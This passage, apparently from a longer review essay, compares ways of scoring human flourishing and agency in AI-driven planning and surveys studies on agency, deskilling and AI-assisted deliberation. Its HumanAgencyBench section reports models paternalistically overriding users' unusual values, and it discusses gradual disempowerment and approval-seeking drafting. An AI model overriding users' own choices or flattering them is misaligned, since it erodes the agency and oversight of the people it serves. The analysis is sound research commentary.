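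To get a geometric mean, we multiply the six scores and take the sixth root. Equal percentage changes in a score then have equal effects, so a fall from 4 to 2 lowers the mean by the same percentage as a fall from 8 to 4. Hilliard and colleagues use this rule so that a model can't make up for very bad advice in one area with good advice in the others. The rule makes sense if the goods depend on one another, for example, if people enjoyed friendship much less once they could no longer choose their friends.

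But the geometric mean protects agency only weakly. If agency fell to 3 instead of 2, the mean would rise to 7.49 and the plan would pass. The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers ran from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, every score would be one point higher, and the plan would raise the geometric mean from 8.16 to 8.18. The rule would then allow the plan, even though nobody's life would be any different. A geometric mean therefore makes sense only if zero means that none of the good is present, and it is hard to say what it would be to have no meaning or no character.

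A minimum score for agency is justified if agency is more than one good among six. People with very little agency can't reverse the plan if it goes wrong, or insist that the planners have measured the wrong things. The other five scores are trustworthy partly because people can still complain about them. The disadvantage of a minimum is that a tiny difference in agency can decide whether a plan is rejected. With a minimum of 5, a plan that leaves agency at 5.0 may pass while one that leaves it at 4.9 fails, even if the second would save thousands of lives.

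A minimum should also limit what planners do to people without restricting how people run their own lives. A woman who enters a strict convent gives up many choices, but she chose to do so, and forcing her to keep more options open would hardly increase her agency. The minimum should apply to individuals or groups as well as to the average, because an average of 5 could mean that half the population is at 8 and half at 2.

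### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues developed an index to judge AI projects by more than profit. They weight physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being and add the results to get flourishing, *F*. Their *Return on Flourishing* is the change in *F* divided by the resources invested.

Ranking projects by benefit per pound can mislead. Suppose an app costs £1 million and raises a town's score by 0.1, while a school programme costs £20 million and raises it by 1. The app raises the score by 0.1 per £1 million and the programme by only 0.05, although the programme does ten times as much good in total. If the town could buy ten equally good apps, it should probably do so, but if there is only one, the programme may be the better choice.

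Ruan and colleagues judge a project by more than the ratio. They would normally approve it only if its return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise, no dimension falls below an agreed threshold, and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights and measures, and there must be no better feasible alternative. In their example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the project before expanding it.

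However, autonomy is not one of the six dimensions. It appears in this example because somebody chose to measure it among the workers, and another project's managers might not. Ruan and colleagues also propose that AI systems maximise α × profit + β × flourishing, with β approaching 1 as society becomes richer. If the two weights add up to 1, the weight on profit falls towards 0, but a system maximising this sum could still sacrifice agency because *F* does not directly include it. The three researchers say that their index is not ready to be an AI's reward function. They have not tested it in a field trial, and the company is hypothetical.

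### Flourishing Value Theory

In a separate paper, Ruan makes agency much more central. *Flourishing Value Theory* defines the value of a project as the lasting difference it makes to what people and communities can do and be, compared with what would have happened without it. The definition accounts for who gains and who loses and, following Sen, treats real opportunities as valuable. Agency includes informed choice, freedom from manipulation, and the ability to leave, appeal and change one's aims.

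The theory replaces the single score with a *profile*, which lists the effects on each group separately. Institutions may still calculate a summary score for a particular decision if they publish their assumptions. They may trade one good for another as long as neither falls below its minimum level, and agency has its own minimum. If the six-domain plan's agency score of 2 is below that minimum, the plan fails however large its other gains are.

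Ruan's main example compares two firms that use the same AI to halve the human hours needed for each unit of output. The first lays off workers quickly, monitors the rest closely and passes most of the gains to shareholders. The second phases in the change, shares profits, shortens the working week and lets employees contest automated decisions. The AI is equally productive in both, so Ruan concludes that we should evaluate it together with the institution that uses it.

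That conclusion is convincing, but the comparison is easy because the second firm does better for its workers in every respect Ruan lists. The theory is less helpful when goods conflict. It requires planners to set minimum levels but leaves the levels to democratic and professional judgment. This is probably unavoidable, since no formula could show whether the minimum for agency should be 3 or 5. Like the Return on Flourishing, the theory has not yet been tested on a real project.

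### Helping people pursue their own ends

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, come closest to the third approach, which does not require an AI to maximise anyone's flourishing. They think that most AI safety research tries to prevent harm, and that a system can avoid every forbidden act without doing people much good. They propose *positive alignment*, in which AI systems remain safe and actively support flourishing, and users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. They refuse to choose among the main theories of well-being, and expect pleasure, fulfilled desires, objective goods and virtues to support one another.

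They base their treatment of agency on a distinction between guidance a person has consented to and goals somebody else imposes. Suppose Maya, who is learning Italian, tells her assistant to give her hints instead of translations. One evening she is tired and asks for the translation. If the assistant reminds her of her plan, it is helping her with an aim she chose. If its makers had decided that everyone ought to learn Italian, the same reminder would be paternalistic. Maya must also be able to cancel the arrangement, so that she isn't bound by a decision she made last month.

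Laukkonen and colleagues propose several ways to measure success. Researchers could follow users for long periods and record changes in their autonomy, skill and resilience. They could also check whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while teaching her to do it alone. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

This approach still favors some values over others. Laukkonen and colleagues admit that nobody can design an AI from a neutral standpoint, and that some political and cultural traditions rank values such as personal agency below collective stability or institutional authority. An assistant's default settings also matter a great deal because many users never change them, so a system that lets everybody choose their own idea of flourishing may in practice give most people the one its makers chose.

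An existing benchmark covers part of this ground. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each. They define agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in one's environment, which includes some effectiveness as well as choice. A judge model started each answer at 10 points and took points off for specified faults. The averages were low:

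| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
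| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for essential missing information | 24.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about newer ones. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1 per cent. An assistant that is good at protecting people from bad decisions may also protect them from eccentric ones.

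People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated a sample of the answers, agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model's agreement with the human average was higher, at 0.58. Some users just want a recommendation, and refusing to give one could go against a choice they have already made. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge these trade-offs and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

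### Can good planning reduce agency?

Suppose an AI plans a town's buses so well that everyone's journey is a fifth shorter. The residents have become more effective, because they reach their destinations sooner. They still govern themselves if the council can reject the timetable and somebody knows enough to propose another. If nobody can do either after thirty years, the residents no longer govern themselves in this matter, even though the buses still run on time. People therefore can't tell from good results whether they have kept control, and may have little reason to check.

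*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole society without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, competition will encourage institutions to use it, and each replacement may be reasonable by itself. But the institutions will then have less reason to respond to human wishes. Workers can't gain anything by striking, for example, if nobody needs their labor. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to regain influence in another, since people who have lost economic power will find it harder to influence the state.

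The argument makes deep redundancy politically important. The retired doctor may lose little by not being needed, but a whole population that nobody needs may lose its bargaining power, and with it the means to protect everything else it values.

One objection is that democracies already look after many people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners, for example, often do rather well because they vote. But their votes count in states that still depend on other people's work and obedience, so it is uncertain whether votes alone would be enough. A more hopeful objection is that AI could make institutions more responsive. An honest AI official that carried out every lawful decision of a parliament might serve voters better than a human official with personal ambitions. This would work only while voters could tell whether the AI was honest and replace it if it was not. The danger Kulveit and colleagues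 describe is plausible, but nobody has observed the whole process.

People also need enough judgment of their own to supervise the machines. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the fall, but the result fits the worry that skills decline when people stop relying on them.

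An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand Turkish school students suggests that an assistant's design affects whether it weakens people's skills. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students who had no help, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Students who used a version that gave hints improved even more in practice and did about as well in the exam as those who had never had help, but no better. Neither study measured whether people can still govern themselves.

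### AI-assisted deliberation

AI might also help people make decisions together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues asked small groups in Britain to write down their opinions on public questions. An AI system drafted statements that it predicted the members would endorse, the members criticised the draft they liked best, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

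A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and a statement that most people endorse may still be vague or mistaken. The system also chose its drafts by predicting approval, so it could favour statements that please people, as other preference-based methods do. In its favour, the participants wrote the opinions, criticised the drafts and judged the result. The system helped them work out how to live together, whereas one that inferred their reflective wishes could have left them out entirely.

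The public has also had some influence on AI systems. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked a representative sample of about a thousand people to draft principles for a language model. The model trained on these principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI later surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the document that sets out how its models should behave. It rejected some proposals as too risky, including one for customised political content.

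The company may have been right about the risks. But the people it surveyed could advise it, not overrule its decision. If an AI planned a whole society on the same terms, the plan could reflect most of the citizens' views without letting them govern themselves.
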